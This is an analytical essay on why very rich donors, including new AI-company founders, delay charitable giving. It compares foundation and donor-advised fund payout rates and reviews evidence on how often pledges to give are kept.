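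Some of the possible causes can be seen in tax data. One is that the very rich hold little of their wealth as cash. Balkir and colleagues found that 58% of the top 400's wealth was in private businesses, and 74% for those outside the top 100. Their companies also keep most of what they earn. The listed ones paid out 19% of their pre-tax profits as dividends, and the private corporations 7%. The average household in the group was worth $8 billion but reported an income of $189 million. From that income it paid about $50 million in income and payroll taxes and gave about $51 million, or 27%, to charity.

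A shortage of cash explains only part of the lag. The same average household owned $3.3 billion in shares of listed companies, about 65 times what it gave in a year. It could have donated many of those shares without selling them, and the tax rules favour doing so.

Some owners may hold on to shares to keep their votes, since a founder who gives away half of a controlling stake could lose control of the company. People whom Ditkoff and colleagues interviewed for Bridgespan mentioned wealth "tied up in family businesses", which could mean the shares were hard to sell or the family wanted to stay in charge. The tax data can't separate these two reasons, and nobody has measured how much the wish for control delays giving.

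### Nothing happens to a donor who waits

Ditkoff and colleagues thought donors most often delay because there is no penalty for waiting. A charity asking for money competes with other charities and with the donor's option of leaving the money where it is. Bradach describes talking with people over 75 who said they would give away most or all of their money but had no plan for doing it.

Records of bequests fit this account. *Patterns of Giving by the Wealthy*, a 2018 study by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, used the tax returns of people who died in 2007. Those who left more than $100 million bequeathed to charity, on average, about 100 times what they had given in a typical year in the last five years of their lives. For estates under $2 million, the multiple was only 3.5, according to a summary by PG Calc, a fundraising software company. The richest people therefore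 postponed far more of their giving, even though giving while alive can reduce income tax as well as estate tax.

The comparison leaves out anything donors put into a foundation more than five years before death, so it probably overstates how much giving they postponed. It also can't show why they waited. The pattern would look the same for people who mean to give but never get round to it and for people who like being rich and don't mind giving the money up once they are dead.

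Most of the money doesn't go to charity at death either. Bradach cites federal data in which estates worth $50 million or more leave about 20% of their value to charity. Only about half of them leave anything, so those that do must give around 40% on average. The estates reported on tax returns are also usually much smaller than the fortunes reported in magazines. Balkir and colleagues found that when unmarried people on the Forbes list died, the reported value of their estates was 39% of Forbes's estimate, probably because of legal techniques that make assets look less valuable to the tax authorities.

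Some evidence also suggests that outside pressure changes how much people give. Congress let the estate tax lapse for 2010, which removed the tax incentive to leave money to charity. Ditkoff and colleagues report that this cut charitable bequests by 37%, or $4.4 billion.

### What donors and their advisers report

Other explanations rest almost entirely on interviews. Ditkoff and colleagues drew on 60 interviews, 27 of them with very rich people or their advisers and the rest with foundation leaders and other experts. Open Impact's *The Giving Journey* (2018) used conversations with more than 50 people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had between $10 million and $1 billion, most of them self-made. They were found through the authors' own contacts, so they were probably already interested in giving. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Overcoming Psychological Barriers to Giving*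 draws on more than 75 interviews with donors, advisers and the staff of family offices, which manage rich families' affairs. Interviews like these can show what donors find difficult, but not how much faster they would give if the difficulty went away.

Lack of time is often cited as a reason giving lags. Many of the people in Open Impact's study were running companies and raising children, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *6 Ways to Attract and Nurture Self-Made Donors* (2018). Bradach says that most donors spend at most a day a week on giving, while those who have given away a large part of their wealth, such as Bill Gates and Laura and John Arnold, work on it nearly full-time. This could mean that lack of time limits giving, or that people who are determined to give make the time.

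Many busy donors don't want to hire people and let them decide. Bradach has seen major donors insist on approving expenses as small as $10,000, even when they employ professional staff. In the Asterisk conversation, Reich said that in his experience, wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to spend their money while they are alive and to avoid building a large organisation, but can usually manage only two of the three. Coefficient Giving, which began with one couple's money, now has about 180 staff. Reich proposes that donors give their money to organisations like that one. Berger, who runs it, expects well under half of the new AI donors' money to follow its advice.

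Donors also worry about making mistakes. Bradach finds that they rarely think about their grants the way an investor thinks about start-ups. An investor with ten start-ups can be happy if two do very well and three fail. Elon Musk said on a podcast in 2025 that giving money away for the appearance of goodness was easy, but that doing it "for the reality of goodness" was very difficult. Mistakes can also be public. When Jeff Bezos asked for ideas on Twitter, he got 18,000 replies within a day, and he later faced a good deal of criticism for not acting on them quickly. Ditkoff and colleagues link this caution to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain. In experiments, people who stood to lose $10 on a coin toss would bet only if they could win at least $20. Those experiments used ordinary gambles, so applying the result to billionaires' grants is a guess.

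Family disagreements can also delay giving. Ditkoff and colleagues give the example of conservative parents who want to support religious institutions and liberal children who prefer social justice. The National Center for Family Philanthropy lists fear of awkward family dynamics among its ten barriers, along with too many choices. Neither source estimates how often such disagreements delay a gift.

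Wealth managers commonly charge a percentage of the assets they look after, so a client who gives away half of a fortune halves the fee. In a 2018 survey by the wealth manager U.S. Trust, which Ditkoff and colleagues cite, 40% of wealthy respondents said their advisers weren't good at discussing their personal or charitable goals. But no one has shown that clients of fee-charging advisers give less than similar people without them. Well-meant advice can also slow donors down. Bradach admits that Bridgespan made clients more cautious by telling them that philanthropy was hard work that needed strategy and careful analysis. Bridgespan now tells clients not to overthink it.

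People who become rich suddenly may face all these difficulties at once. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes new AI donors as disoriented when their wealth becomes liquid, as lawyers, financial advisers and colleagues all offer opinions. It reports that some would-be donors pull back.

One attempt suggests that better information about charities isn't enough to make wealthy donors give much more. In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, began paying for better data on charities, hoping these donors would use it and give more. It stopped after eight years, having concluded that the effect was small. Donors wanted to do their own research. Bradach thinks they find it easier to commit money to charity than to choose recipients, since the fastest-growing methods of giving, including bequests and donor-advised funds, let them commit money and put off choosing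 who gets it. These methods may increase the giving rate without getting money to working charities any sooner.

### The case for waiting

Some delay could be deliberate and sensible. A donor who invests $1 million at 7% a year has almost $2 million after ten years and $3.9 million after twenty. Waiting ten years therefore does more good if a dollar given then achieves more than about half as much as a dollar given now. Founders who expect their company to grow much faster than 7% a year have a stronger reason to wait if they are right, but much of their wealth is in that one company, and its shares could collapse.

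The other argument for waiting is that donors learn. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ultra Rich Face Insecurities About Giving, Report Finds*, experienced donors say they spent years doing research and getting to know charities and other donors before they could give on a large scale. A founder would probably choose better grants five years after their company goes public than five months after. But much of that learning comes from making grants, so the need to learn is a stronger reason to start small than to wait.

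In the Asterisk conversation, Berger and Reich both argued for spending sooner. Berger's reason was that much more money is coming. If new donors are about to fund the best remaining opportunities in a field, a grant today can pay for something that would otherwise go unfunded, and can help build organisations able to use the later money. (The same reasoning could favour waiting until the influx is over.) Reich pointed out that AI company staff often expect AI to bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years. If they believe that, they should expect philanthropy to be less needed afterwards, and should spend quickly. Some work also needs an early start because it takes so long. Bridgespan studied 15 major social changes, including the near-eradication of polio, and found that almost 90% had taken more than 20 years.

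These are arguments about when to make grants, not reasons for a donor to keep the money personally in the meantime. A foundation or donor-advised fund can hold the same shares, so the donor can hand them over now, let them grow and decide on recipients later. John and Ann Doerr's foundation did well by holding technology shares. A donor who keeps the shares can still change their mind, spend the money or leave it to their children.

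Spreading gifts over several years can make sense for tax reasons, because deductions are capped each year and a founder who gives everything at once may lose most of the deduction. That doesn't justify leaving all the gifts until death, when there is no income left to deduct them from.

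## How fast foundations and donor-advised funds pay out

Charities still have to wait for grants after a founder puts shares into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, though most people would count the pledge as kept by then. Large American foundations typically pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Donor-advised funds as a whole pay out between 17% and 25%, depending on how the rate is calculated. The large accounts a founder would open seem to pay out more slowly, and some accounts pay nothing for years.

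### What the 5% rule requires

With the allowance for working cash, the 5% rule works out at 4.925% of a foundation's average assets. If the foundation spends 7% of that amount on staff and offices, it only needs to give about 4.6% of its assets in grants.

Gifts to donor-advised funds also count. The OpenAI Foundation had promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, and in the Asterisk conversation Reich said it could legally keep that promise by paying into such a fund. Berger suspected that the foundation would consider this off limits.

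Because each year's payout is due a year later, a foundation's payments lag behind its assets when those assets grow quickly. Suppose a foundation's shares rise steadily from $10 billion to $15 billion in one year and to $20 billion the next. Its assets average about $12.5 billion in the first year, so it owes about $616 million for that year. If it pays at the end of the second year, the payment is only 3.1% of what it then holds.

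Something similar may have happened at the Lilly Endowment, which is now the largest American foundation and holds shares in the drugmaker Eli Lilly. Its assets have more than doubled since 2022 because of demand for weight-loss drugs. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gilded Giving 2026* that the endowment paid out 3.4% in 2023 and 3% in 2024, then reached 5% in 2025 for the first time since 2009. They blame low payouts at large foundations on weak enforcement and clever accounting, but the delay built into the rule could explain much of Lilly's shortfall. A foundation that holds mostly Anthropic shares could show the same pattern if their price keeps rising.

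### What foundations pay in practice

Most of the largest foundations stay close to the minimum. Collins and colleagues found that the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion had a median payout rate of 5.1% in 2024, and only 23 of them paid out 10% or more. Foundations' investments returned about 7.2% a year over the five years to 2025, so a foundation that earned the average return and paid out 5.1% would grow by about 2% a year.

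The foundations of Giving Pledge signers have paid out faster. In a 2025 audit, Collins and colleagues found a median payout rate of 9.2% for the 44 foundations set up by living 2010 signers, which held $120 billion in 2023. The median was 6.5% for the foundations of signers who had died. One possible reason is that living donors can keep giving a foundation money to pass on, as Buffett did with his yearly gifts to the Gates Foundation.

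These medians give a small family foundation the same weight as the Gates Foundation, so they don't show how quickly the typical dollar is paid out. They also leave out gifts that donors make outside their foundations. The foundation of Marc Benioff, who founded the software company Salesforce, and his wife Lynn paid out 9.8% of its assets in 2024, but the couple have given far more, about $1.1 billion, directly to charities.

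Private foundations together gave out $119 billion in 2024, a payout rate of 8.1%, according to *7 Top Takeaways from the New 2025 DAF Report for Nonprofit Fundraisers* by Chariot, which sells payment services for donor-advised funds. This rate is higher than the 5.1% median for the largest foundations partly because it divides the year's spending by assets at the start of the year, when they were smaller. It may also include running costs, as the National Philanthropic Trust did when it put foundations' "grants and expenditures" for 2023 at $114 billion.

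### One year of grants, four payout rates

The newest national figures for donor-advised funds come from *Annual DAF Report 2025* by Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues (2025), academic researchers who took over the yearly count from the National Philanthropic Trust, a large sponsor of such funds. TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context* quotes their totals for the 2024 fiscal year. Donors contributed $89.64 billion, the funds granted $64.89 billion, and assets grew by 27.5% to $326.45 billion, which implies that assets were about $256 billion at the start of the year.

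The headline payout rate was 25.3%, but the same $64.89 billion in grants can give a much lower figure.

| Grants divided by | Amount | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at the start of the year | $256 billion | 25.3% |
| Assets at the end of the year | $326 billion | 19.9% |
| Assets at the start of the year plus the year's contributions | $346 billion | 18.8% |
| Assets at the end of the year plus the year's grants | $391 billion | 16.6% |

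ABC News' *Donor-advised fund assets top $250 billion* quotes the headline payout formula from the earlier reports as "this year's grants divided by last year's total assets". The formula counts grants made from this year's contributions but leaves those contributions out of the assets, so a fast-growing sponsor's payout rate can exceed 100%. According to Chariot's *What's Ahead in DAF Fundraising 2026*, Charityvest, a small sponsor, had a payout rate of 118% after taking in $265.5 million and granting $119.2 million. It could therefore report paying out more than all its assets in a year when they more than doubled.

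Adding contributions to the starting assets fixes this problem, because the sum is roughly what donors could have granted during the year. By that measure, donor-advised funds paid out 18.8%, still more than twice the foundations' 8.1%.

The funds still grew. Contributions exceeded grants by about $25 billion, and the remaining $46 billion or so of growth must have come mostly from investments in a year of strong stock markets. Collins and colleagues report that assets at four of the largest sponsors, including Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, have grown about 64% faster than grants since 2017. By 2025 these sponsors held an average of $6.84 for every dollar they granted that year, a payout rate of about 15% of year-end assets.

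The average payout rate across sponsors also depends on how it is calculated. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor-Advised Funds*, a defence of the funds by an advocacy group for donors, examined 40 large community foundations, which are local charities that also sponsor such funds. From 2020 to 2022, their payout rates averaged 17.1%, while the median averaged 14.8%. Pooling all their money gave a rate between 22% and 27.4%, depending on the year. None of the 40 averaged less than 5%, but some accounts may still have paid nothing, because grants from active accounts can offset inactive ones at the same sponsor.

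### The accounts behind the average

An overall payout rate can hide large differences between accounts. If two of four equal-sized accounts pay out nothing, one pays out 10% and the last pays out 70%, the overall rate is 20%. Sponsors don't publish the records researchers need to find out whether real accounts differ this much. The best available records are in the Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative's *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024), for which 111 sponsors volunteered anonymous data on 57,539 accounts from 2014 to 2022. The Gates Foundation funded the research.

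The researchers divided each account's yearly grants by its assets at the start of the year plus contributions, and averaged the result over 2020 to 2022. The mean across accounts was 18%, but the median was 9%.

| Average yearly payout, 2020–22 | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| Above 0% but below 4% | 15% |
| 4% to 10% | 16% |
| 10% to 50% | 37% |
| Above 50% | 10% |

More than a third of donor-advised fund accounts paid out less than 4% a year, which is less than a foundation would have had to pay out. The mean payout rate was 18%, twice the median, because a minority of donors emptied their accounts quickly. The tenth of accounts that paid out more than half their money each year contributed at least 5 of those 18 percentage points.

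Of the inactive accounts, 45% had opened in 2020 or later, and their owners may have been about to start giving. But about 18% of older accounts were also inactive. Sponsors usually have rules for inactive accounts. The Philanthropy Roundtable found such rules at all the large national sponsors whose policies it could check, covering 89% of the accounts in that group. These rules don't set a payout rate, though, and the account-level study counted an account as active if it made one small grant in three years.

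Inactive accounts are also smaller than average, so their share of the money is smaller than their share of accounts. Among accounts with less than $10,000, 29% made no grants in the three years, compared with 9% of those with $10 million or more. But large accounts that do make grants usually pay out a smaller share of their assets. The mean payout rate was 31% for accounts under $10,000, 9% for those between $1 million and $10 million, and 11% for those above $10 million.

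The 11% figure is the most relevant to a founder's account. Accounts above $10 million were 1% of the sample, but they held 60% of the assets and made 51% of the grants. Weighted by dollars, the whole sample paid out 16.5% in 2022, which suggests that these large accounts paid out about 14%. That is well below the headline national rate but more than most large foundations pay out.

Even this figure may not apply to the largest donors. To protect donors' anonymity, sponsors withheld about 63 accounts, most above $100 million. The researchers also left out sponsors that specialise in complex assets, and those sponsors might well handle a founder's private shares. The national sponsors in the study held less than 6% of all national sponsors' assets. But at least one gap makes payouts look lower than they are, because some sponsors supplied no data on closed accounts, and a donor who closes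 an account pays out everything in the last year. The mean payout rate was about five percentage points higher among sponsors that included closed accounts.

### How long a contribution stays

The Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative also measured how long donors took to grant as much as they had first put in. Two-thirds made no grant in the year they opened the account. By the third year, 54% had granted at least half of their opening contribution. By the eighth year, 58% had granted as much as they had first put in, and 8% had still made no grant.

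The researchers conclude that most money stays in these accounts for only three to five years. Their figures don't quite show that, because they are based on the number of accounts, not dollars, and a few very large accounts hold most of the money. A donor who has granted as much as they first contributed may also have plenty left from investment growth and later contributions.

The Philanthropy Roundtable cites Fidelity Charitable's finding that after five years, donors have granted 76% of the dollars they contributed. If the money grew by 7% a year, this would require an annual payout rate of almost 20%, which is higher than the study suggests for accounts above $10 million. However, Fidelity's figure covers all its donors and doesn't show how quickly the largest ones give.

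### Grants that only move money between funds

A donor can recommend a grant from one donor-advised fund to another, for example when changing financial adviser. The national totals count this transfer as a grant, although no working charity has received anything, and the receiving sponsor records it as a contribution. When the money reaches a charity, it counts as a grant again. Transfers therefore make the totals overstate both how much donors give to the funds and how quickly the funds pay out.

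Allardice and Goldberg say that a "substantial portion" of payouts consists of such transfers, but they give no number. The tax form behind the national report doesn't list transfers separately. Chariot notes that the recipient's name doesn't show whether a grant is a transfer either, because most sponsors also raise money for their own work. A grant to a community foundation could go into another donor's account or to the foundation's own programmes.

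Transfers between donor-advised funds probably don't explain why these funds appear to pay out faster than foundations. If a quarter of all grants in 2024 were transfers, the headline rate would fall from 25.3% to 19%. About two-thirds of the grants would have to be transfers to bring it down to the foundations' 8.1%. The foundations' rate would also need correcting, because some of their grants go to donor-advised funds. But a transfer can make the rate for a single account completely misleading, because an owner who moves all $100 million in an account to a new sponsor appears on paper to have paid out everything.

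### What tax filings cannot show

Anyone can work out a private foundation's payout rate from its tax return. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund reports only the combined contributions, grants and assets of all its accounts. It lists the charities it has funded, but not which account paid for which grant. If a founder puts $1 billion into an account at a large sponsor, outsiders can't tell from the filings how much of it has been granted, or even that the account exists.

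The filings are enough to compare causes in aggregate. TaxProf Blog quotes an analysis by Brian Mittendorf and Helen Flannery, which found that nearly 6% of payments from donor-advised funds go to charities that lobby or have related political groups, compared with 3.6% of money from other sources. That may be mildly encouraging for organisations that work on policy, but the figures don't cover AI specifically.

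The figures also come out late. The totals for 2024 were published in December 2025, and 27% of the sponsors they cover have fiscal years that end in June, so half of the year those sponsors reported on fell in 2023. Money that Anthropic's employees put into donor-advised funds in 2027 may not show up in national totals until late 2028, and then only as part of much larger sums.

Charities usually know more than the public about whose account a grant came from. In the account-level study, donors made fewer than 4% of grants anonymously, though these made up 9% of the money granted. A survey of AI safety organisations could therefore show which donors' accounts were funding them, but not how much money remained in those accounts.

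### Reich and Berger on donor-advised funds

In a July 2026 Asterisk conversation about AI fortunes, Rob Reich and Alexander Berger disagreed about whether donor-advised funds are a serious problem. Reich called the funds "a scandal" and argued that they let charitable money sit after the donor has received the full tax benefit. He expected the new AI donors to be especially slow to give, because they are young, busy and unlikely to work on philanthropy full-time, and because advisers would offer them an easy place to leave the money while they learned.

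Berger didn't count donor-advised funds among his top two or three problems with how the tax system treats charity. They hold about $300 billion, he said, roughly half a year of American giving. He also thought they paid out around 20% a year, far more than the 5% typical of foundations, though he admitted he might have "absorbed industry propaganda". Reich agreed that industry reports give 15% to 20%, but said they don't include figures for each fund. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years, he said, while others leave the money there for life.

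The account-level study fits Reich's description of how much donors differ, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that the money "typically sits idle" for a long time. Within three years, 78% of accounts had made at least one grant, and most had granted their full opening contribution within eight. Berger's 20% payout rate is a fair summary of the national totals but probably too high for accounts above $10 million. Their rate of 11% to 14% is still more than twice that of the median large foundation.

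Reich's worry about the new AI donors is harder to dismiss, because their accounts will be new. Of the accounts that opened in 2020 or later, 35% had made no grants by the end of 2022. Many of those donors had only just started, but a charity that needs money in the first two years after a listing would also be relying on donors who had only just started.

The comparison with foundations also can't show that the choice of vehicle makes donors give faster or slower. Donors who want a family institution to last for generations have more reason to set up a foundation than donors who want to give quickly, and this probably explains some of the gap in payout rates. The choice of vehicle may have little effect on how fast a donor gives if they already intend to give 15% a year. A foundation's legal minimum matters most for donors who would otherwise make no grants.

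### What happens to $100 million

Suppose a founder gives $100 million in shares to a foundation or fund and adds nothing later. The assets earn 7% a year, and at the end of each year the foundation or fund grants a fixed percentage of what it held at the start of that year. With a payout rate of 5%, the assets grow by 2% a year. At 10% they shrink by 3% a year, and at 20% by 13%.

| Payout rate | Total grants after 5 years | Total grants after 10 years | Left after 10 years | Grants pass $100 million in |
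|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $26 million | $55 million | $122 million | year 17 |
| 10% | $47 million | $88 million | $74 million | year 12 |
| 20% | $77 million | $116 million | $25 million | year 8 |

The 5% row is close to the median large foundation's payout rate. The 10% row is near the average for donor-advised accounts above $10 million, and Berger thought AI donors might reasonably reach that rate. The 20% row is close to the rate for donor-advised funds as a whole. An account that made no grants would grow from $100 million to $197 million in ten years.

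The slowest payer eventually gives away the most dollars because it keeps more money invested, but that takes a long time. After ten years, the 5% foundation has granted less than half as much as the 20% fund. If all the growth came from a rising share price, the foundation would still own 62% of the shares the founder gave it.

If the shares rose faster, by 20% a year, a foundation that paid out 5% would grant about $102 million over ten years, nearly twice as much as in the table, and would still hold $405 million.

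## Experiments and follow-up records on people who pledge

Only 22 signers of the Giving Pledge had died by the 2025 audit, too few to show why some people keep such promises and others don't. There is more evidence about people with ordinary incomes. Economists have run experiments in which people promise a small donation and can later back out, and two organisations that collect pledges have tracked what their members gave afterwards. In a Danish experiment, at least 60% of people who promised a donation never paid. Among people who promised a tenth of their income for life, about 30% record any gift in the fifth year after signing.

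### Agreeing now and paying later

People are more likely to agree to a gift when the payment comes later. James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia, economists at the University of California, San Diego, studied this in a two-week experiment. In the first week, they asked participants to decide on the spot whether to give $5 to a charity. Half would pay immediately if they agreed, and the other half would pay later. More people agreed in the group that would pay later.

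Andreoni and Serra-Garcia explain this more by image than by impatience. Someone who agrees to give looks generous immediately, whenever the money leaves their account. In the published version, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) build this into their model, in which a donor starts to benefit from a gift as soon as they decide to make it. Impatience is the more obvious explanation, since losing $5 next week hurts less than losing it today, but the standard models of impatience and temptation couldn't account for major patterns in their data.

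The Bonn economist Armin Falk and his co-authors tested a similar idea with larger sums in *Intertemporal Altruism*. They separated the satisfaction of choosing to give from the satisfaction of the gift taking effect. They found that both motives were common, but that people with more of one tended to have less of the other. If the same is true of very rich donors, some may get most of their satisfaction from announcing a pledge and have less reason to get the money to a charity quickly.

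Still, people who agree to pay later do sometimes pay. Breman (2011), in *Give more tomorrow*, reported two field experiments with people who already gave to charity every month. She asked them to raise their monthly donation immediately, in one month or in two months. Donors who could wait agreed to larger increases on average, and follow-up data showed that the effect lasted. (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia describe the actual delays as about two and six weeks.)

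Breman's donors were more likely to keep their promise than the average person who makes one. They had already shown that they were willing to give, and because a monthly donation normally continues until the donor cancels it, they could keep their promise to give more by doing nothing after agreeing to the increase.

### When the donor has to act

Toke Fosgaard and Adriaan Soetevent worked with a Danish charity to study people who said they would rather donate by mobile phone. Unlike cash donors, who pay when the collector asks, these people could put off paying until the collector had gone. The researchers used data from the payment app MobilePay rather than relying on what people said they had given.

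The University of Copenhagen (2022), where Fosgaard works, reported that at least 60% of people who promised to donate never did. The donations made by app were larger than the average cash gift. But if only 40% of people who promise pay, the average app donation must be 2.5 times the average cash gift for a promise to raise as much, on average, as a cash gift.

Fosgaard's explanation is that people want to seem kind but would prefer not to pay. Some may also have forgotten, or found it a nuisance to open the app. Payment records don't show which reason applies, and the difference matters for very rich donors because they have staff to remind them.

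### Whether a firmer promise helps

The Danish experiment also varied how firmly people committed to an amount and whether they had a deadline for paying (Fosgaard and Soetevent, 2025, *Increasing Charitable Giving by Mobile Phone*). Some donors did not have to name an amount. Others stated one aloud, and a third group also had it written down and signed by the collector.

Fosgaard and Soetevent (2018) reported in *Promises undone* that donors who named an amount kept their promise more often. The more formal the commitment, the closer the donation came to the amount promised. The researchers designed the firmer promises to make breaking them feel worse, but a written note could also work as a reminder.

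However, many people refused to name an amount when asked, and those who refused gave significantly less. Those who named one may therefore have been more likely to pay anyway. A fair test compares everyone the collectors asked for an amount with everyone they didn't ask, and the gains tend to shrink in such comparisons. Across economic experiments, pledges often go unpaid and have had little effect on the total charities receive.

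Thanking people may work better than pressing them. In *The Pledging Puzzle*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2019) let participants pledge a gift and found that different kinds of donor chose to do so, which means a charity can learn something about people's motives from whether they pledge. When the researchers thanked those who had pledged, significantly fewer backed out. This might be because people feel guilty about letting down somebody who has already thanked them.

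In all these experiments, people who broke a promise faced at most some embarrassment. None tested a promise that a court could enforce, so they provide only indirect evidence about binding pledges. They do suggest that binding terms would put some people off. In *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016) found that people preferred to keep the option of changing their minds, whereas people whose choices shift over time more typically want a way to commit themselves, as a dieter might keep no chocolate in the house. A substantial minority were tempted to give more than they had planned, rather than less.

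A binding pledge can therefore raise more money only if better follow-through more than makes up for the lost signers. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would sign a loose promise and 40% of them would pay, which makes 20 donors. If 90% of those who signed a binding promise would pay, at least 23 people would have to sign it to produce more than 20 donors.

### Ten per cent of income for life

Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asks people to give at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities for life. Its pledge isn't legally binding, and members don't have to report their donations, though the organisation encourages them to. Some Anthropic employees have signed it. Members are 29 on average when they sign.

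Giving What We Can publishes unusually detailed records. The table below combines its yearly counts for people who signed between 2013 and 2023. The later rows cover only people who signed early enough to be included in them.

| Year after signing | Pledgers | Recorded any gift |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8,427 | 60% |
| Second | 7,856 | 43% |
| Third | 6,388 | 38% |
| Fourth | 5,181 | 33% |
| Fifth | 4,163 | 30% |
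| Sixth | 3,642 | 28% |
| Eighth | 2,137 | 28% |
| Tenth | 504 | 26% |

Most of the drop comes in the first few years, and the share then stays between 26% and 28%. These figures count a gift of any size, so the share who gave the full 10% must be lower. They also leave out people who formally ended their pledge, but only around 200 of the about 8,600 people who signed in these years, or 2%, are missing from the table. As with the Giving Pledge, so few people resign that counting resignations would miss almost everyone who has stopped giving.

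The people who continue give about as much as before. Among 2020 signers, those who recorded a gift in a given year gave an average of $7,900 in their first year and $8,900 in their fourth. But the share who recorded a gift fell from 71% to 37%, so the average across all 2020 signers dropped from $5,640 to $3,260.

### What happened to the silent majority

Pledgers who record no donations may still be giving. To find out, Giving What We Can surveyed pledgers about their donations in 2023 (Whitfield, 2025, *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*). About 65% of the people who had signed before 2023 recorded no gift that year. Only about 10% of the non-recorders in the survey sample replied, compared with 37% of those who had recorded a gift, but 28 of the 48 non-recorders who answered said they had donated. If those 48 were typical, the organisation had missed almost $25 million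 in donations.

Whitfield found that implausible and followed up with 50 of the people who hadn't replied, by email and in some cases on LinkedIn. The six who gave a figure for their donations to highly effective charities all said zero. Two others said they had donated but didn't say how much.

This suggests that most silent pledgers weren't giving. If none of the people who ignored the first survey donated, only about 5% of the non-recorders gave anything, and just under 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. (The evaluation later says 40% may *not* be donating, which looks like a slip for 60%.) If the people who answered the first survey were typical, the share who gave would be about 73%. The true figure is probably much nearer 40%, though that estimate rests partly on six answers.

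Not everyone who gave nothing had broken the pledge. Most of those who answered the follow-up said they intended to give in future or had too little income, and a member with no income owes nothing under a 10% pledge. The survey also asked only about highly effective charities, so someone who gave only to a local hospital would be counted as giving nothing. On the other hand, some recorded gifts may never have happened. Members can enter a monthly donation, and the system used to keep counting it until they cancelled the entry, even if they had stopped paying. Whitfield's preliminary analysis suggests that correcting for this could cut the estimate of an average pledger's lifetime recorded donations by 20% or more.

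Whitfield fitted a curve to the records to estimate what a pledge is worth. The share of pledgers recording a gift *t* years after signing is

27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*.

The first term is the share of pledgers who keep recording gifts in the long run. The second is the extra share who record gifts early on, and it shrinks by 48% a year. Over a 35-year career, the curve adds up to about 10.4 years of recorded giving per pledger. At an average of $8,491 a year, that comes to $88,000, or about $101,000 once Whitfield adds 14% for gifts that members didn't record. If every pledger gave the average amount every year, the total would be $297,000. Under this model, a pledge therefore brings in about a third of what it would if nobody stopped, assuming that those who stop would have given as much as those who continue.

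Earlier estimates were more optimistic. The *EA Survey 2018 Series*, a survey of people in the effective altruism movement, reports that Giving What We Can calculated in 2014 that 5.8% of members stopped reporting donations each year. At that rate, 74% would still have been reporting after five years. But the organisation counted members as having stopped only after two years without a reply, and it had far fewer years of data. Its evaluation for 2020 to 2022 also found that the average pledger's giving held steady or rose over time, but its next evaluation reversed that finding.

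The newest evaluation, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, finds that people drop out even faster than Whitfield estimated. But those who stay give more over time, so its estimate of an average pledger's lifetime giving is still about $100,000. It also finds that people who first tried a temporary pledge were much more likely to keep the lifelong one. The trial may build a habit or weed out people who would have stopped anyway.

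A pledge organisation can lose most of its members and still collect much of the money if its few largest donors keep giving. In 2023, 18 major donors, fewer than 1% of the pledgers who recorded a gift, gave 22% of the money. Whitfield excluded four others from these figures, who averaged more than $1 million a year, because they said the organisation hadn't influenced their giving.

### A legally binding pledge by founders

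Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to make a legally binding commitment to give away a share of what they personally receive at an exit, when their company is sold or goes public. These entrepreneurs are in a position much closer to an AI founder's than people who promise to donate from a salary, because their wealth is in shares and the payment is due at the exit.

Founders Pledge said in April 2025 that its 2,050 members had pledged more than $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion, or about 13% of the amount pledged. That percentage is not a fulfilment rate, because many members sign at the seed stage, years before any exit, and owe nothing if their company fails.

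Founders Pledge already had far more pledges than exits in its early years. By September 2017, its members had made 1,021 pledges worth about $338 million, according to notes of a conversation with David Goldberg of Founders Pledge, published by the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Founders Pledge valued each pledge by multiplying the company's valuation by the founder's stake and the percentage pledged. There had been only 29 exits, which it expected to bring in $18.24 million, or about 5% of the value pledged.

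Measuring how reliably founders keep their pledges requires dividing what they have paid by what they owed after their exits. The published totals include what members have given but not how much has fallen due. The 13% could mean that 13% of the pledged money has fallen due and members have paid all of it, or equally that 26% has fallen due and they have paid half. The donations may also include gifts beyond what members pledged.

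More recent figures from Founders Pledge show large donations and grants. Its *Impact Summary*, with data to March 2026, puts members' donations to date at over $1.7 billion. Another page, *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of*, gives a total of over $2 billion without explaining the difference. In 2025, 241 new members joined, and Founders Pledge counted $1.5 billion in new pledges, $359 million in contributions and $297 million in grants.

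Founders Pledge members donated $839 million from 2015 to the end of 2022, but the organization counted only $284 million in grants to charities and funds that would use the money. Some of the rest may still have been in charitable vehicles, and some may have gone to charities by other routes. In 2025, grants equaled 83% of contributions, so the money may now be moving faster.

None of this shows whether the legal commitment makes founders more likely to pay. As with the Giving Pledge, there is no comparison group, and founders who sign a contract may already be more eager to give. A contract probably has some effect, since even a collector's signature on a slip of paper seems to have brought donations closer to what people promised. But nobody has measured how much a contract affects gifts of millions.

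### From $5 to a billionaire

These results don't establish a 40% base rate for AI founders. Several are close to that figure, but only by coincidence, because they measure different things. At most 40% of the Danes paid the single small donation they had promised. Just under 40% of Giving What We Can's pledgers probably gave in 2023, counting anyone who gave something that year. Of the Giving Pledge's dead signers, 36% had given away half their wealth, which they had a lifetime to do.

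Lack of income, forgetting and the bother of making a payment can all lead people to break small promises, but these reasons hardly apply to a billionaire. A founder who gives away 80% of a $10 billion stake, for example, still has $2 billion. Journalists also watch famous founders, whereas the collector who took the Danish donors' pledges had left before they had to pay. These differences suggest that founders could keep their pledges more reliably than the people in the experiments.

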